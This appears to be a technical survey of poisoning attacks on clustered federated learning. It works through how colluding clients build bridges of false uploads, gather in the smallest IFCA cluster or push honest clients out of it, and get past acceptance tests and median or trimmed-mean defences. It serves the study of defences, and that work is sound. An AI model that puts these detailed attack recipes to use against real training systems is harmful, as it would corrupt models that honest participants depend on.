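With two honest groups and no attack, training settles where the groups' weighted gradients cancel, which makes their updates exactly opposite. A constant false upload changes this balance. Let groups A and B be equally large, with updates $g_A$ and $g_B$, and let $f$ of the $m$ clients be attackers that all upload the vector $b$. The average is zero when

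$$\frac{m-f}{2}\,(g_A + g_B) + f\,b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_A + g_B = -\frac{2f}{m-f}\,b$$

The honest updates must now cancel the false ones as well as each other, so they generally no longer point in opposite directions.

For a concrete case, let each group's loss be half the squared distance from its optimum, $p_A$ or $p_B$, and let each update be the negative gradient. Then the model settles at

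$$\theta^* = \frac{p_A + p_B}{2} + s, \qquad s = \frac{f}{m-f}\,b$$

Without an attack, the model would settle halfway between the optima, so $s$ is the shift the attackers cause. Let $D$ be the distance from the halfway point to either optimum, which is also the length of an honest update when there is no attack.

If the attackers push sideways, at right angles to the line between the optima, both honest groups pull back towards that line, and this gives their updates a common part. Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to

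$$\frac{\|s\|^2 - D^2}{\|s\|^2 + D^2}$$

The table shows how long each false upload has to be, in multiples of $D$, with 20 clients.

| Attackers | Upload length for similarity −0.6 | for similarity 0 | for similarity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

A hard sideways push, however, exposes the attackers. Both honest groups pull against it, so their uploads have negative similarity to the false ones. Once the shift exceeds about $0.58D$, the honest groups are more similar to each other than to the attackers, and the first split separates the attackers from everyone else. The honest groups stay together for now, and without the attackers their model can return to the halfway point.

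A push along the line between the optima is harder to detect. Suppose A and B have eight clients each, and four attackers each upload a vector of length $4D$ pointing from B's optimum towards A's. This shifts the joint model by exactly $D$, so it settles at A's optimum, as if group A had been given more weight. A's true gradient is zero there, so its members' updates consist only of noise.

The separation theorem no longer applies, because it requires each client's noise to be shorter than its true gradient. With independent noise, A's members have a similarity of about 0 to each other, to the attackers and to B's members, while B's and the attackers' updates point in opposite directions. The merging procedure quickly puts B's eight clients in one block and the four attackers in another. A's members then join these blocks largely by chance. Often the procedure stops with one A client on its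 own and all the other clients, honest and malicious, in a single cluster. The acceptance quantity is again about 0.71.

This attack requires little knowledge, because an attacker with data from group A can lengthen its upload until the model it receives fits that data as well as possible. The model doesn't have to reach A's optimum exactly. If A's members have noise of length $0.1D$, their relative noise is 0.1 without an attack. It rises to 0.5 when the model has moved 80% of the way from the halfway point to A's optimum, and to 1.0 at 90%. Above the theorem's limit for two distributions, 0.71, a correct split is no longer guaranteed, although with random noise the split would often still be correct.

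### Building a bridge between two groups

The merging procedure joins clusters through their most similar members, so false uploads placed between two groups can link them. Suppose two honest groups have exactly opposite updates, without noise, and $n$ attackers space their uploads evenly across the 180° between them. Neighbouring uploads are then $180°/(n+1)$ apart. Any split that separates the two groups has to cut at least one link in this chain, so the highest similarity across the split and the acceptance quantity become

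$$\alpha_{cross}^{max} = \cos\frac{\pi}{n+1}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{cross}^{max}}{2}} = \sin\frac{\pi}{2(n+1)}$$

| False uploads in the bridge | Angle between neighbours | Highest similarity across the split | Acceptance quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.26 |

If $\gamma_{max}$ is 0.5, one false upload is not enough to block the split, but two are, however many honest clients there are.

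The uploads in a bridge can also be very short. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, note that clustering by cosine similarity considers only an update's direction, and they discuss attackers who exploit this by making their uploads longer. A bridge can instead use tiny uploads, which count as much as long ones in the similarities but barely change the average or the model. A limit on upload length would therefore not stop it.

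With three or more honest groups, attackers can choose which ones stay together. For example, three equal groups, A, B and C, may have updates 120° apart. A single false upload halfway between A and B is 60° from each. The server can still split off C correctly, because no false upload lies between it and the others. When the server then tries to separate A from B, their remaining updates are 180° apart, so the attackers need a second false upload between them to block the split at a $\gamma_{max}$ of 0.5.

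A bridge between noise-free groups can block a split, but it can't put an honest client on the wrong side. Clients in the same group have a similarity of 1, so the procedure merges each group completely before it uses any link in the bridge. If the server accepts a split, it divides the groups somewhere along the bridge of false uploads. A blocked split still does harm because incongruent clients keep training one model. With two groups of equal size, the misassignment rate among honest clients is then one half.

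The bridge can move an honest client across a split only if every link in it is stronger than the weakest link holding an honest group together. In the earlier example, the six clients' similarities correspond to updates in a plane, with A1, A2 and A3 at 0°, 20° and 50° and B1, B2 and B3 at 170°, 195° and 213°. The weakest link inside group A is the 30° between A2 and A3. Four attackers send updates at 74°, 98°, 122° and 146°, which divides the 120° between A3 and B1 into five links of 24° each. The merges now run as follows.

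1. B2 and B3 are 18° apart and form a cluster.
2. A1 and A2 follow at 20°.
3. The five links of 24° connect A3, the four false uploads and B1.
4. B1 and B2 are 25° apart, so their two clusters merge. Two clusters remain and the procedure stops.

One cluster contains A1 and A2, and the other contains A3, all of group B and the attackers. A3 is misassigned, as in the second row of the earlier table of clusterings, where the adjusted Rand index is 0.32. With only three false uploads, the bridge's links would be 30° long and tie with the link between A2 and A3.

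### What the acceptance test still prevents

The server in this example may reject the bad split. The most similar pair across the split is A2 and A3, which are 30° apart, so the acceptance quantity is sin 15°, or 0.26. The server rejects the split if $\gamma_{max}$ is 0.26 or more.

If $\gamma_{max}$ is a true upper limit on the relative noise of all honest clients, the server rejects every split that separates two honest clients with the same distribution. This guarantee depends only on the noise of those two clients, so it holds for any number of attackers.

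In the example, A1 and A3 are 50° apart. Noise can cause such an angle only if at least one of the two has a relative noise of sin 25°, or 0.42. A valid $\gamma_{max}$ is therefore at least 0.42, and a server that uses it would never move A3 into group B. But at this setting, two false uploads between A3 and B1 can block the correct split, because they leave links of 40° and an acceptance quantity of 0.34, which is below $\gamma_{max}$. A lower $\gamma_{max}$ would make splits harder to block, but it would also make it easier to separate honest clients who belong together.

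The protection also disappears when a group's true gradient is close to zero, as it is in a cluster that is already pure. Attackers create the same situation by pushing the joint model to one group's optimum. This is how the attacks described earlier can pass the acceptance test.

### Noisy updates and what the attackers need to know

Real updates contain noise, which weakens the links inside honest groups. Suppose each honest client's noise is random and equal in length to its true gradient. Two clients from the same group then have a similarity of about 0.5, and two from opposite groups about −0.5, which is an angle of 120°. Two false uploads between one A client and one B client divide this angle into three links of 40°, each with a similarity of 0.77, which is stronger than any link between honest clients. The procedure first joins these two clients through the false uploads, then attaches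 the others in an order that depends on small differences in noise. It usually stops with a single honest client on one side and everyone else on the other.

The acceptance quantity for this split is 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the correct split without an attack. If $\gamma_{max}$ is between these values, the bridge blocks the split. If $\gamma_{max}$ is below 0.50, the server accepts the split, which isolates an honest client and leaves the two groups together.

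A server can split clients this noisy only by giving up the protection of a valid $\gamma_{max}$. The true relative noise is 1, and the acceptance quantity can never exceed 1, so a server with a valid setting would never split anything. The simulation by Sattler and colleagues suggests that a setting below the actual noise works well if all clients are honest, but none of its clients chose their uploads to exploit the setting.

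The most demanding version of this attack requires the attackers to know the current update of an honest client from each group. Attackers who hold data from both groups do not need to know anyone else's update. Two of them can train honestly, one on A's data and one on B's, and use their own updates as the ends of the bridge. Each of these updates has a similarity of about 0.5 to those of the honest members of its group. Two more attackers upload the false updates in between, so the attack takes four attackers in total.

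If there are only two groups, data from one can be enough. Near the point where training settles, B's updates are roughly opposite to A's, so an attacker with A's data can reverse its own update and use it in place of a B client's. The bridge then has to span 180°, which three uploads in between divide into links of 45°, so the attack takes five attackers in total. All these counts depend on the idealised noise but not on the number of honest clients.

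The attackers also have to know when to act. Every client receives the model at the start of each round, and the difference between two successive models is the average update, so any client can tell when training has stalled. The attackers don't know $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$, but short bridge uploads take almost no effort, so they can send them every round. The optional secret reordering of parameters doesn't stop them either, because they are clients and therefore know the order.

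### When the server splits off the attacker

Many attacks on the joint model are not designed to produce uploads that resemble a group's updates, so the server may isolate the attacker. If an upload has low similarity to every honest update, the merging procedure leaves it until last, and the attacker ends up in its own cluster, training a model that no honest client uses.

In their 2020 conference paper *On the Byzantine Robustness of Clustered Federated Learning*, Sattler, Müller, Wiegand and Samek applied the unmodified clustering method to populations in which some clients behave unpredictably or try to disturb training. Fraunhofer HHI's *Federated Learning*, a research overview from the institute where Sattler and Samek worked, reports that the method can "reliably detect byzantine clients" and remove them by placing them in different clusters, but it gives no detection rates. The finding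 is plausible for attackers whose uploads conflict with everyone else's. It is little evidence about bridging, which requires an attacker to choose its upload's direction with the merging procedure in mind. An attacker that only wants to damage the joint model has no reason to do that.

Isolating attackers can also delay the separation of honest groups. The server splits only one cluster in two at a time, so attackers whose uploads all differ from one another may each require a separate split. Depending on how far the attackers have shifted the model, the remaining clients may have to train for some time before the next split. In the earlier CIFAR-10 test with permuted labels, the splits were 50 rounds apart, so four such attackers could in the worst case delay the honest groups' separation by 200 rounds. If the attackers stop shifting the model before they are split off, the delay may be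 only a few rounds.

An isolated attacker may be able to return if the system lets anyone register. To place clients that join late, Sattler and colleagues store the updates from just before each split. A newcomer trains the model from before the first split, joins the side with the stored update most similar to its own, and repeats this at each later split until it reaches a final cluster. A removed attacker can therefore join under a new identity, upload honest updates until it is placed in the cluster it wants, and then start poisoning.

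### The closest available experiment

Li and colleagues tested a defence that resembles one step of bipartitioning. In every round, the server splits the updates into two groups by cosine similarity, discards the smaller group and averages the larger. Unlike bipartitioning, the defence trains only one global model and compares clusters by the average similarity between their members (average linkage) rather than by the closest pair alone. The test used 20 clients, five of them malicious.

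The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the images distributed randomly and evenly among the clients. In the last column, the server first shortens any update longer than the median length of all past updates.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Clustering | Clustering with shortened updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| Flipped labels | 69.5 | 75.6 | 63.1 |
| Reversed training steps | 10.0 | 10.0 | 78.0 |
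| Random noise | 10.0 | 10.0 | 78.8 |
| Reversed honest average, half length | 76.2 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| Reversed honest average, 100 times the length | 10.0 | 10.0 | 78.4 |
| Small deviations within the honest spread | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

Clustering alone recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to flipped labels. Attackers who flip labels train on data that contradicts everyone else's, as clients from a different distribution would. But clustering alone failed against reversed training steps, random noise and the reversed average at 100 times its length, where accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

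Li and colleagues attribute the failures against random noise and the lengthened average to the length of the uploads. Length probably also explains the failure against reversed training steps, because shortening the updates restored accuracy there too. Shortening an update does not change its direction, so the server would still sort the same updates into the same two groups. Shortening could not have made such a difference if clustering had excluded the attackers in every round, so the larger group must have contained false uploads in at least some rounds. With uploads this long, one such round may be enough to ruin the model. This is an inference from the accuracies, because the table does not show which clients the server discarded.

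The results apply less directly to bipartitioning, because the tested defence clusters from the first round, while bipartitioning trains by plain averaging until the model settles. Until the first split, the relevant results are therefore those in the plain averaging column. When attackers upload the honest average reversed and scaled by 100, five attackers among 20 clients turn the overall average into −24 times the honest one. The model moves away from a good solution in every round and may never settle, in which case the server would never attempt a split or isolate the attackers.

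The half-length version of the same attack only shortens the average, to 62.5% of what it would be if all clients were honest, so training settles in the same place but more slowly. At that point, the honest average and the false upload are both zero. A zero upload has no direction, and the formula for cosine similarity divides by zero. The published protocol does not say what the server should do in that case, so the outcome depends on the implementation.

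Distributing the images evenly favours the defence. When Li and colleagues gave the clients strongly different mixes of classes, clustering reached 61.5% accuracy without an attack. Even with shortened updates, accuracy fell to 31.2% when attackers sent the reversed average at 100 times its length, and to 24.3% when they reversed the training steps. These figures are more relevant to clustered federated learning, which is meant for clients with different data, although a system with several models might do better than one that trains a single model.

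None of the attacks in the table takes the clustering into account, but Li and colleagues also designed one that does. It assumes that the attackers know the server's rule and all honest updates. They first run the clustering on the honest updates alone, which gives two honest clusters with an average similarity of $\delta$ between them. They then look for the upload direction $e_1$ that solves

$$\min_{e_1}\ \cos(e_1, e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(e_1, e') > \delta$$

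where $e$ is the direction of the correct update and $e'$ is the direction of the larger honest cluster's centre. The false upload deviates as far as possible from the correct direction while staying close enough to the larger cluster to join it.

This attack is derived for average linkage, and Li and colleagues give a variant for complete linkage, which compares clusters by their least similar members. They don't cover other types, including the single linkage used in bipartitioning. Single linkage should be easier to attack, because a false upload has to be close to only one member of a cluster rather than to its centre. The attacker can then place a second false upload close to the first, a third close to the second, and so on, each further from the honest clients.

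### Backdoors that the split conditions miss

Some attacks produce no conflict for the server to detect. A backdoor makes a model respond in a particular way when an image contains a chosen feature, such as a small mark. If the honest clients' images never contain this feature, one model can learn both the normal task and the backdoor, so the attackers and the honest clients are formally congruent. Their updates all shrink as training converges, none exceeds $\varepsilon_2$, and the server does not attempt a split.

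*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) tested whether several clustering methods separate clients whose data contain backdoor features. These clients had unusual data rather than falsified parameters. A method labelled "CFL", probably bipartitioning, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 on MNIST and 0.00 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CFL was 92.4% accurate on clean images but 39.9% accurate on the backdoor test, where a reference method that knew the true groups reached 97.6%. A server would score 0.00 if it never split the clients, which could happen because the clients were congruent or because the thresholds were unsuitable.

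## Poisoning when clients choose their own cluster

In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), the server keeps several models, and each client joins the cluster whose model fits its own data best. Because the server doesn't compare uploads to form groups, false uploads cannot link two groups through a merging procedure, as they can in bipartitioning. But a malicious client can claim to belong to any cluster, and if it spoils that cluster's model, honest clients may leave for a cluster whose data differ from theirs.

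### One round of IFCA

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, start with $k$ models and repeat the following steps.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them all $k$ models.
2. Each client computes the loss of every model on its own data and chooses the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains the chosen model and ignores the others.
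4. It uploads the trained model together with the number of the cluster it chose.
5. The server averages the uploads that name the same cluster, and each average becomes that cluster's new model.

If $S_j$ is the set of clients that named cluster $j$ and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the model that client $i$ uploaded, the last step is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \tilde\theta_i$$

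In a second version, clients upload a single gradient instead of a trained model. The server sums each cluster's gradients, divides by the total number of clients and takes one gradient step. Neither version weights clients by dataset size, so a client gains nothing by lying about how much data it has. In the version with trained models, a client's weight depends on how many others chose the same cluster, so it has a weight of one fifth in a cluster of five and one hundredth in a cluster of a hundred.

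Clients choose a cluster again each time they take part, so an honest client that picks the wrong one can correct the mistake later, whereas bipartitioning has no step for doing this.

Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA without attackers on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with one cluster per rotation. With 2,400 clients holding 100 images each, IFCA reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for a single model shared by everyone and 73.7% for clients training alone. On CIFAR-10 with two rotations, the figures were 81.5%, 77.9% and 34.0%. The single-model results suggest that an attack that only drove all honest clients into one cluster would lower average accuracy by roughly six points on the digits and four on CIFAR-10. An attacker that also corrupted the remaining model could do much more harm.

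### Good starting models and a known number of clusters

In IFCA, roughly correct models lead most clients to choose the right cluster, and those clients' updates then improve the models. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this loop converges if the starting models are good enough. For linear regression, every starting model has to be within $\Delta/4$ of its cluster's optimal parameters, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the optima of any two clusters. The correct model for a client is then at most $\Delta/4$ from that client's optimum, and every other model is at least $3\Delta/4$ away. The part of the expected loss that a better model could remove grows with the square of this distance, so it is at least nine times larger for a wrong model than for the right one. Each round then halves the models' distance from their optima, up to an error that depends on the amount of data.

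For a broader class of convex losses, the starting models must be even closer, by a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. The proofs also assume that all clients take part in every round with fresh data.

Nobody knows the optimal parameters in advance, so Ghosh and colleagues used random starting models and several restarts. In their synthetic tests, they counted a trial as a success if at least one of ten random starts led to models close to the true parameters. A real server can't compare its models with the true parameters, so it would probably have to choose between runs by the losses clients report, and malicious clients can report false losses.

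The early rounds may also be the easiest to attack. Before the models have specialised, a client's losses on them can be nearly equal, so a small change to one model may change which cluster the client chooses. None of the published experiments discussed here measures this.

The server also has to know $k$. If $k$ is too small, incongruent clients have to share a model, and if it is too large, congruent clients can end up split between models. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2022) describes the need for good starting models and a known $k$ as crucial shortcomings of IFCA.

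### Gathering in the smallest cluster

The server cannot check a client's choice of cluster because it cannot compute the losses without the client's data. Tao and colleagues therefore assume that a Byzantine client can name any cluster and upload any vector. *Robust clustered federated learning against malicious agents* (Ngoh, Pal Majumder and Lingjie, 2024), whose defence takes a median in each cluster, also lists false cluster reports as a separate threat. Getting into a cluster is much easier in IFCA, where an attacker needs no suitable data, than under bipartitioning, where its update must be similar to those of the members.

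Suppose 20 of 400 clients are malicious, and the 380 honest clients form ten clusters of 38. If the attackers spread out evenly, each cluster has two of them among its 40 members, or 5%. If they all choose the same cluster, they make up 20 of its 58 members, or 34%. If the clusters differed in size, the attackers would get the largest share by choosing the smallest one.

The server does not announce the cluster sizes, but an attacker can estimate them. When clients upload trained models, a false model at distance $L$ from the current one moves the cluster's average by $L/|S_j|$, plus whatever the other members contribute. The attacker sees the result the next time it takes part, because the server sends every participant all $k$ models. If $L$ is 100 and the model has moved by about 2, the cluster has about 50 members.

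Random sampling makes the problem worse. If the server picks 40 of the 400 clients in each round, the target cluster has on average 3.8 honest participants and 2 attackers, but these numbers vary. Assuming that honest clients choose correctly, the attackers equal or outnumber them in about 28% of rounds, and a median gives no protection in those rounds. If all 400 clients take part in each round, the attackers never make up half of the cluster's participants.

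### Driving honest clients out

A small example shows how a poisoned model changes the grouping. Each model has one parameter, and a client's loss is the squared distance between the model and the client's own optimum. Group A has six honest clients with their optimum at 0, and group B has three with their optimum at 4. Training has already brought model 1 to 0 and model 2 to 4. Each honest client trains until it reaches its own optimum and uploads the result.

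In round 1, two attackers name cluster 2 and each uploads 16.5. The new model 2 is the average of 4, 4, 4, 16.5 and 16.5, which is 9. The table gives the models and losses at the start of each round.

| Round | Model 1 | Model 2 | A's loss on models 1 and 2 | B's loss on models 1 and 2 | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 and 16 | 16 and 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 and 81 | 16 and 25 | 1 |
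| 3 | 1.33 | 9 | 1.78 and 81 | 7.11 and 25 | 1 |

In round 2, B's clients have a high loss on model 1 but a higher one on model 2, so they move to cluster 1. Three of the nine honest clients are now misassigned. They upload 4 while A's clients upload 0, which pulls model 1 to 1.33 and raises A's loss as well, even though no attacker has uploaded to cluster 1.

B's clients do not return even if the attackers leave after round 1. They can choose again, but no model close to their optimum is left. Honest clients train only the model they choose, so nobody repairs model 2. In the gradient version, a model that no client chooses does not change. In the version with trained models, the published formula then divides by zero, and a sensible implementation would presumably keep the old model. One successful round can therefore remove a cluster permanently, and with more clusters the attackers could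 move on to the next.

The length of the false upload depends strongly on how many attackers gather. With $h$ honest members and $f$ attackers, B's clients leave if each false upload is further from their optimum than

$$L = \Delta\,\frac{h+f}{f}$$

provided the rival model is at its own optimum, a distance $\Delta$ away. In the example, this is $2.5\Delta$. For the cluster of 38 honest clients, it is $20\Delta$ with two attackers but only $2.9\Delta$ with twenty.

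Attackers can also draw honest clients into the cluster they poison. Suppose A's six clients have slightly different optima, at −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two attackers report that they belong to cluster 2 and upload −4.75, which puts model 2 at 0.5. Model 2 now fits the A clients at 0.3 and 0.5 better than model 1 does, so they join cluster 2. B's clients stay, since their loss is 12.25 on model 2 and 16 on model 1, and cluster 2 then contains honest clients from both groups.

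The two A clients count as misassigned but lose nothing, since their new model suits them better than the old one. The attack harms B's clients, who haven't moved. However, the attackers have to keep it up. If they stop after the two clients have moved, model 2 shifts to 2.56 and both clients return to cluster 1. After one more round, the models are back at 0 and 4.

In all these cases, an honest client still uses the best of the $k$ models for its own data. To raise the client's loss beyond that of its next-best model, an attacker has to degrade that model too. This gives IFCA some protection that a single shared model lacks, but how much depends on how well the other models fit the client's data. For clients with unusual data, the next-best model may be nearly useless.

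### A median or trimmed mean in each cluster

Tao and colleagues still let clients choose their cluster, but they replace the server's average within each cluster with either the coordinate-wise median of the members' gradients or a trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

The median of the uploads 4, 4, 4, 16.5 and 16.5 is 4, so B's clients stay. A trimmed mean that removes one value at each end ($\beta$ = 0.2) leaves 4, 4 and 16.5, which average 8.17. B's loss on that model is 17.4, still more than the 16 on model 1, so its clients leave. Removing two values at each end restores the correct model. Trimming helps only if $\beta$ is at least as large as the attackers' share of the cluster, and a third attacker in this cluster would make the median fail too.

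The theorem for the trimmed mean allows for all attackers gathering in the smallest cluster. Let $\alpha$ be the malicious share of all clients and $p$ the share that belongs to the smallest honest cluster. When each client has plenty of data, the condition is approximately

$$\frac{4\alpha}{p} \le \beta < \frac{1}{2}$$

With ten equal clusters, $p$ is about 0.1, so the guarantee holds only if at most about 1.25% of clients are malicious. Tolerating even that many requires the server to discard nearly all the values in every coordinate.

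The factor of 4 is conservative, because the proof relies on only a quarter of a cluster's honest clients choosing correctly in any round. The attackers' share can therefore be as high as $\alpha$ divided by $p/4$. If all honest clients choose correctly, the attackers need as many members as the smallest cluster to defeat a median. With ten equal clusters, that is 9.1% of all clients. Between 1.25% and 9.1%, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the defence may still work. In the small example, $4\alpha/p$ is 2.7, so the theorem gives no guarantee there either, yet the median keeps B's clients in place.

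The full condition has another term on the left for honest clients that join the wrong cluster. Their gradients are outliers there, so trimming has to handle them too. In the proof, the bound on the probability of joining the wrong cluster is inversely proportional to the amount of data per client and to $\Delta^4$. If two clusters' optima are half as far apart, the bound is 16 times higher. The condition therefore allows fewer attackers when clusters are similar.

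The condition for the median also requires $4\alpha/p$, together with a term that grows with the number of parameters, to be below one half. Both guarantees assume good starting models and strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Tao and colleagues call the strict requirement on starting models a limitation and suggest that clients could first send some information to help choose them. Attackers could falsify that information too.

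When the conditions hold, the models approach their optima at a steady rate but stop at some distance from them. For the trimmed mean, the bound on that distance is proportional to the number of parameters and increases with $\beta$. A server that trims heavily to tolerate more attackers therefore gets a weaker guarantee of accuracy.

### The simulations fall outside the theorem

Tao and colleagues tested their method on simulated linear regression with 5% malicious clients. Each client had 100 data points, and the models had between 20 and 500 parameters. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and measured the distance between the learned and true parameters, averaged over the clusters. The table lists the four settings. The last three columns are calculated from the published conditions, with $p$ set to $1/k$ as in the paper, except in the last column, which uses the actual client counts.

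| Clusters | Clients | Attackers | $4\alpha/p$ | Guarantee possible only below | Attackers' share if all join one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 0.4 | 6.25% malicious | 10% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 21% |
| 10 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 34% |
| 15 | 600 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.83% | 44% |

None of the settings meets the condition for the trimmed mean. With five or more clusters, 5% is too many attackers. With two clusters, the theorem could cover 5% only if the server trimmed at least 40% at each end, but it trimmed 5%. The median's condition also fails. With two clusters, the term that depends on the number of parameters is already far above one half at 20 parameters.

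The robust versions generally did better than IFCA with plain averaging, and all methods got worse as the number of clusters grew. An earlier three-stage method, which clusters once and keeps the groups, did best with 20 or 50 parameters but worst with many. These results suggest that the defence can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover, at least against the attackers in the simulation.

Those attackers were not strategic. Each had data generated from a false regression coefficient vector three times as long as the true ones. Like an honest client, it chose the cluster whose model had the lowest loss on its data, but it then computed its gradient at three times the model's parameters to make the upload an outlier. This procedure does not direct the attackers to the same cluster. If they had spread out evenly, each cluster would have contained two attackers and 38 honest clients, and trimming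 5% of the 40 uploads at each end would have removed two from each end, exactly matching the number of attackers.

If the attackers had picked clusters at random, about three of the ten clusters in the third setting would have received more than two attackers. If all 20 attackers had picked the same cluster, trimming would have removed only two or three uploads at each end and left most of the false uploads in the average. The median would have been more robust, since the attackers would have made up less than half of that cluster in all four settings. With 5% malicious clients and the honest clients split equally, the attackers would reach half of the cluster they joined at 19 clusters, slightly more than the largest number tested.

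The measure would also understate the damage from a concentrated attack, because with 15 clusters, one ruined model's distance gets only a fifteenth of the weight in the average. Sending all attackers to one cluster and reporting that cluster separately would be a much stronger test of the method.

### Poisoned models with a low loss

An attacker can corrupt a model without driving honest clients away if the corruption barely changes the model's loss. Suppose a digit classifier is nearly perfect except that it gives every seven a probability of 0.5 of being a "1" and 0.4 of being a "7". It labels every seven wrongly, but if sevens are a tenth of the images, this adds only about 0.09 to its average cross-entropy loss, the usual measure for classifiers. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3. A client would be very unlikely to leave the corrupted model for one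 trained on images with a different rotation.

*Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (García Trillos, Akash and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness in a system without a server, where clients exchange models directly. Each client favours models with a low loss on its own data. This may filter out random or obviously broken models, but a model trained on flipped labels can have a low average loss and still make harmful errors on particular classes.

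García Trillos and colleagues propose that clients use a robustness score as a second criterion, in addition to loss. Each client first keeps the received models with the lowest losses, then averages them with weights that fall exponentially as the score gets worse. For a simplified case with a single group, a common loss and an unlimited number of clients, they prove that honest clients can still reach the intended model under a wide range of attacks. They also report experiments in which the method withstood label flipping in clustered systems. The main practical difficulty is choosing the score, because different attacks may need different scores and someone has to anticipate what the attackers will do.

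Backdoors can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a client's images never contain the feature that triggers the backdoor, the client's loss does not reflect how the model responds to that feature. The backdoor tests in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* used clients whose data differ in visually subtle ways, so the tests do not measure what clients could achieve by lying about their cluster or falsifying their parameters.

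### Attacks on IFCA that nobody seems to have tested

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which attackers deliberately gathered in one IFCA cluster or tried to make honest clients change clusters. Vo and colleagues attack FL+HC and PACFL, which do not let clients choose their cluster. *EBS-CFL* lets clients choose, and it discards negatively correlated gradients to defend against poisoning.

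An attacker would need different methods against Harshvardhan and colleagues' successor to IFCA. Each client first trains a model alone, and the server links clients whose models are close. The server forms clusters from these links and keeps those above a minimum size. The algorithm then repeatedly retrains the models, reassigns clients and merges clusters. It does not need good starting models or a known $k$, and the researchers report an improvement of around 4% over IFCA on real datasets.

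Their method also uses a trimmed mean within each cluster, but to limit the influence of honest clients that are in the wrong cluster. It treats these clients as outliers and then moves them to the closest cluster. Trimming would also limit some false uploads, but reassignment moves a malicious client to another cluster instead of removing it. An attacker could also choose its first model to create links with a particular group. This resembles the bridges in bipartitioning, although here the server forms clusters from all the links together, so a few false links may not be enough to join two large groups. Enough colluding attackers with matching models could also reach the minimum size for a cluster of their own, which is mostly harmless unless honest clients join them.

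## Poisoning when clusters are formed once

Under IFCA, an honest client that lands in the wrong cluster can choose again the next time it takes part. In FL+HC and PACFL, a misplaced client stays where it is, because the server groups the clients only once, at or near the start of training, and each group then trains its own model until the end. An attacker therefore has to mislead the server only once. Vo and colleagues tested their attacks on these two methods.

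### FL+HC clusters the updates

*Federated learning with hierarchical clustering of local updates to improve training* (Briggs, Fan and Andras, 2020) presents FL+HC, which adds a single clustering step to ordinary federated averaging.

1. The server trains a joint model for a fixed number of rounds, with a random fraction of the clients in each round.
2. It then sends the joint model to every client. Each client trains it on its own data and uploads the result, which gives the server one update per client.
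3. The server treats each update as a point with one coordinate per model parameter and calculates the distance between every two points.
4. Starting with each client in its own cluster, it repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when the closest two are further apart than a threshold $T$.
5. Each remaining cluster receives a copy of the joint model and trains it separately.

The distance can be Euclidean, Manhattan (the sum of the differences in all coordinates) or cosine, which ignores the lengths of the updates. The server also needs a rule for the distance between two clusters. Single linkage, which bipartitioning uses, measures the distance between the closest members of the two clusters, and complete linkage measures the distance between the most distant members. Average linkage compares the clusters' averages, and Ward's linkage merges the clusters whose union increases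 the variance within clusters the least.

In FL+HC, the threshold alone determines the number of clusters. Unlike bipartitioning, FL+HC does not wait for training to settle and has no acceptance test. Briggs and colleagues set the threshold to 3.0 for MNIST and 10.0 for FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters, sorted by writer) in one set of tests. In another, they tried a range of thresholds and reported the best result. A real server would need test results from its clients to do this.

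FL+HC works very well when the groups are clear-cut. In a test with 100 clients in four groups, each with a different pair of digits swapped, it reached between 98.4% and 99.2% accuracy in all 16 combinations of timing and client fraction, while a single model can reach at most about 80%. Clustering too early caused errors even without an attacker. When all clients had the same distribution and the server clustered after only one round, it found groups that did not exist, which lowered accuracy very slightly.

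In the FEMNIST tests, which had 367 clients holding between 12 and 386 examples each, some runs failed badly without any attack. In one run, the server selected 20% of the clients per round and clustered after ten rounds. Average accuracy was 6.3% right after clustering and 5.1% at round 50, compared with about 77% for a single model. Briggs and colleagues conclude that in such runs the clustering step grouped dissimilar clients together. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because grouping all the clients together would have given the same 77% as the single model. Training probably broke down in at least some of the clusters. In another run, accuracy fell from 57.6% after clustering to 17.2%, which also suggests that training failed. With the same timing, client fraction, distance and linkage as in the first run, but the best of several thresholds, FL+HC reached 77.4%. A badly chosen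 threshold or an unlucky run can therefore lower accuracy as much as a strong attack, so an experiment on attacks needs an unattacked run with identical settings for comparison.

### PACFL clusters summaries of the data

PACFL forms its clusters without using a model. In *Efficient Distribution Similarity Identification in Clustered Federated Learning via Principal Angles*, Vahidian, Morafah and colleagues (2022) have each client arrange its data as a matrix with one example per column, then apply a truncated singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the data. For images, each direction is a pattern of pixels. The client uploads the first $p$ directions, between three and five in the main experiments, as a signature of its data.

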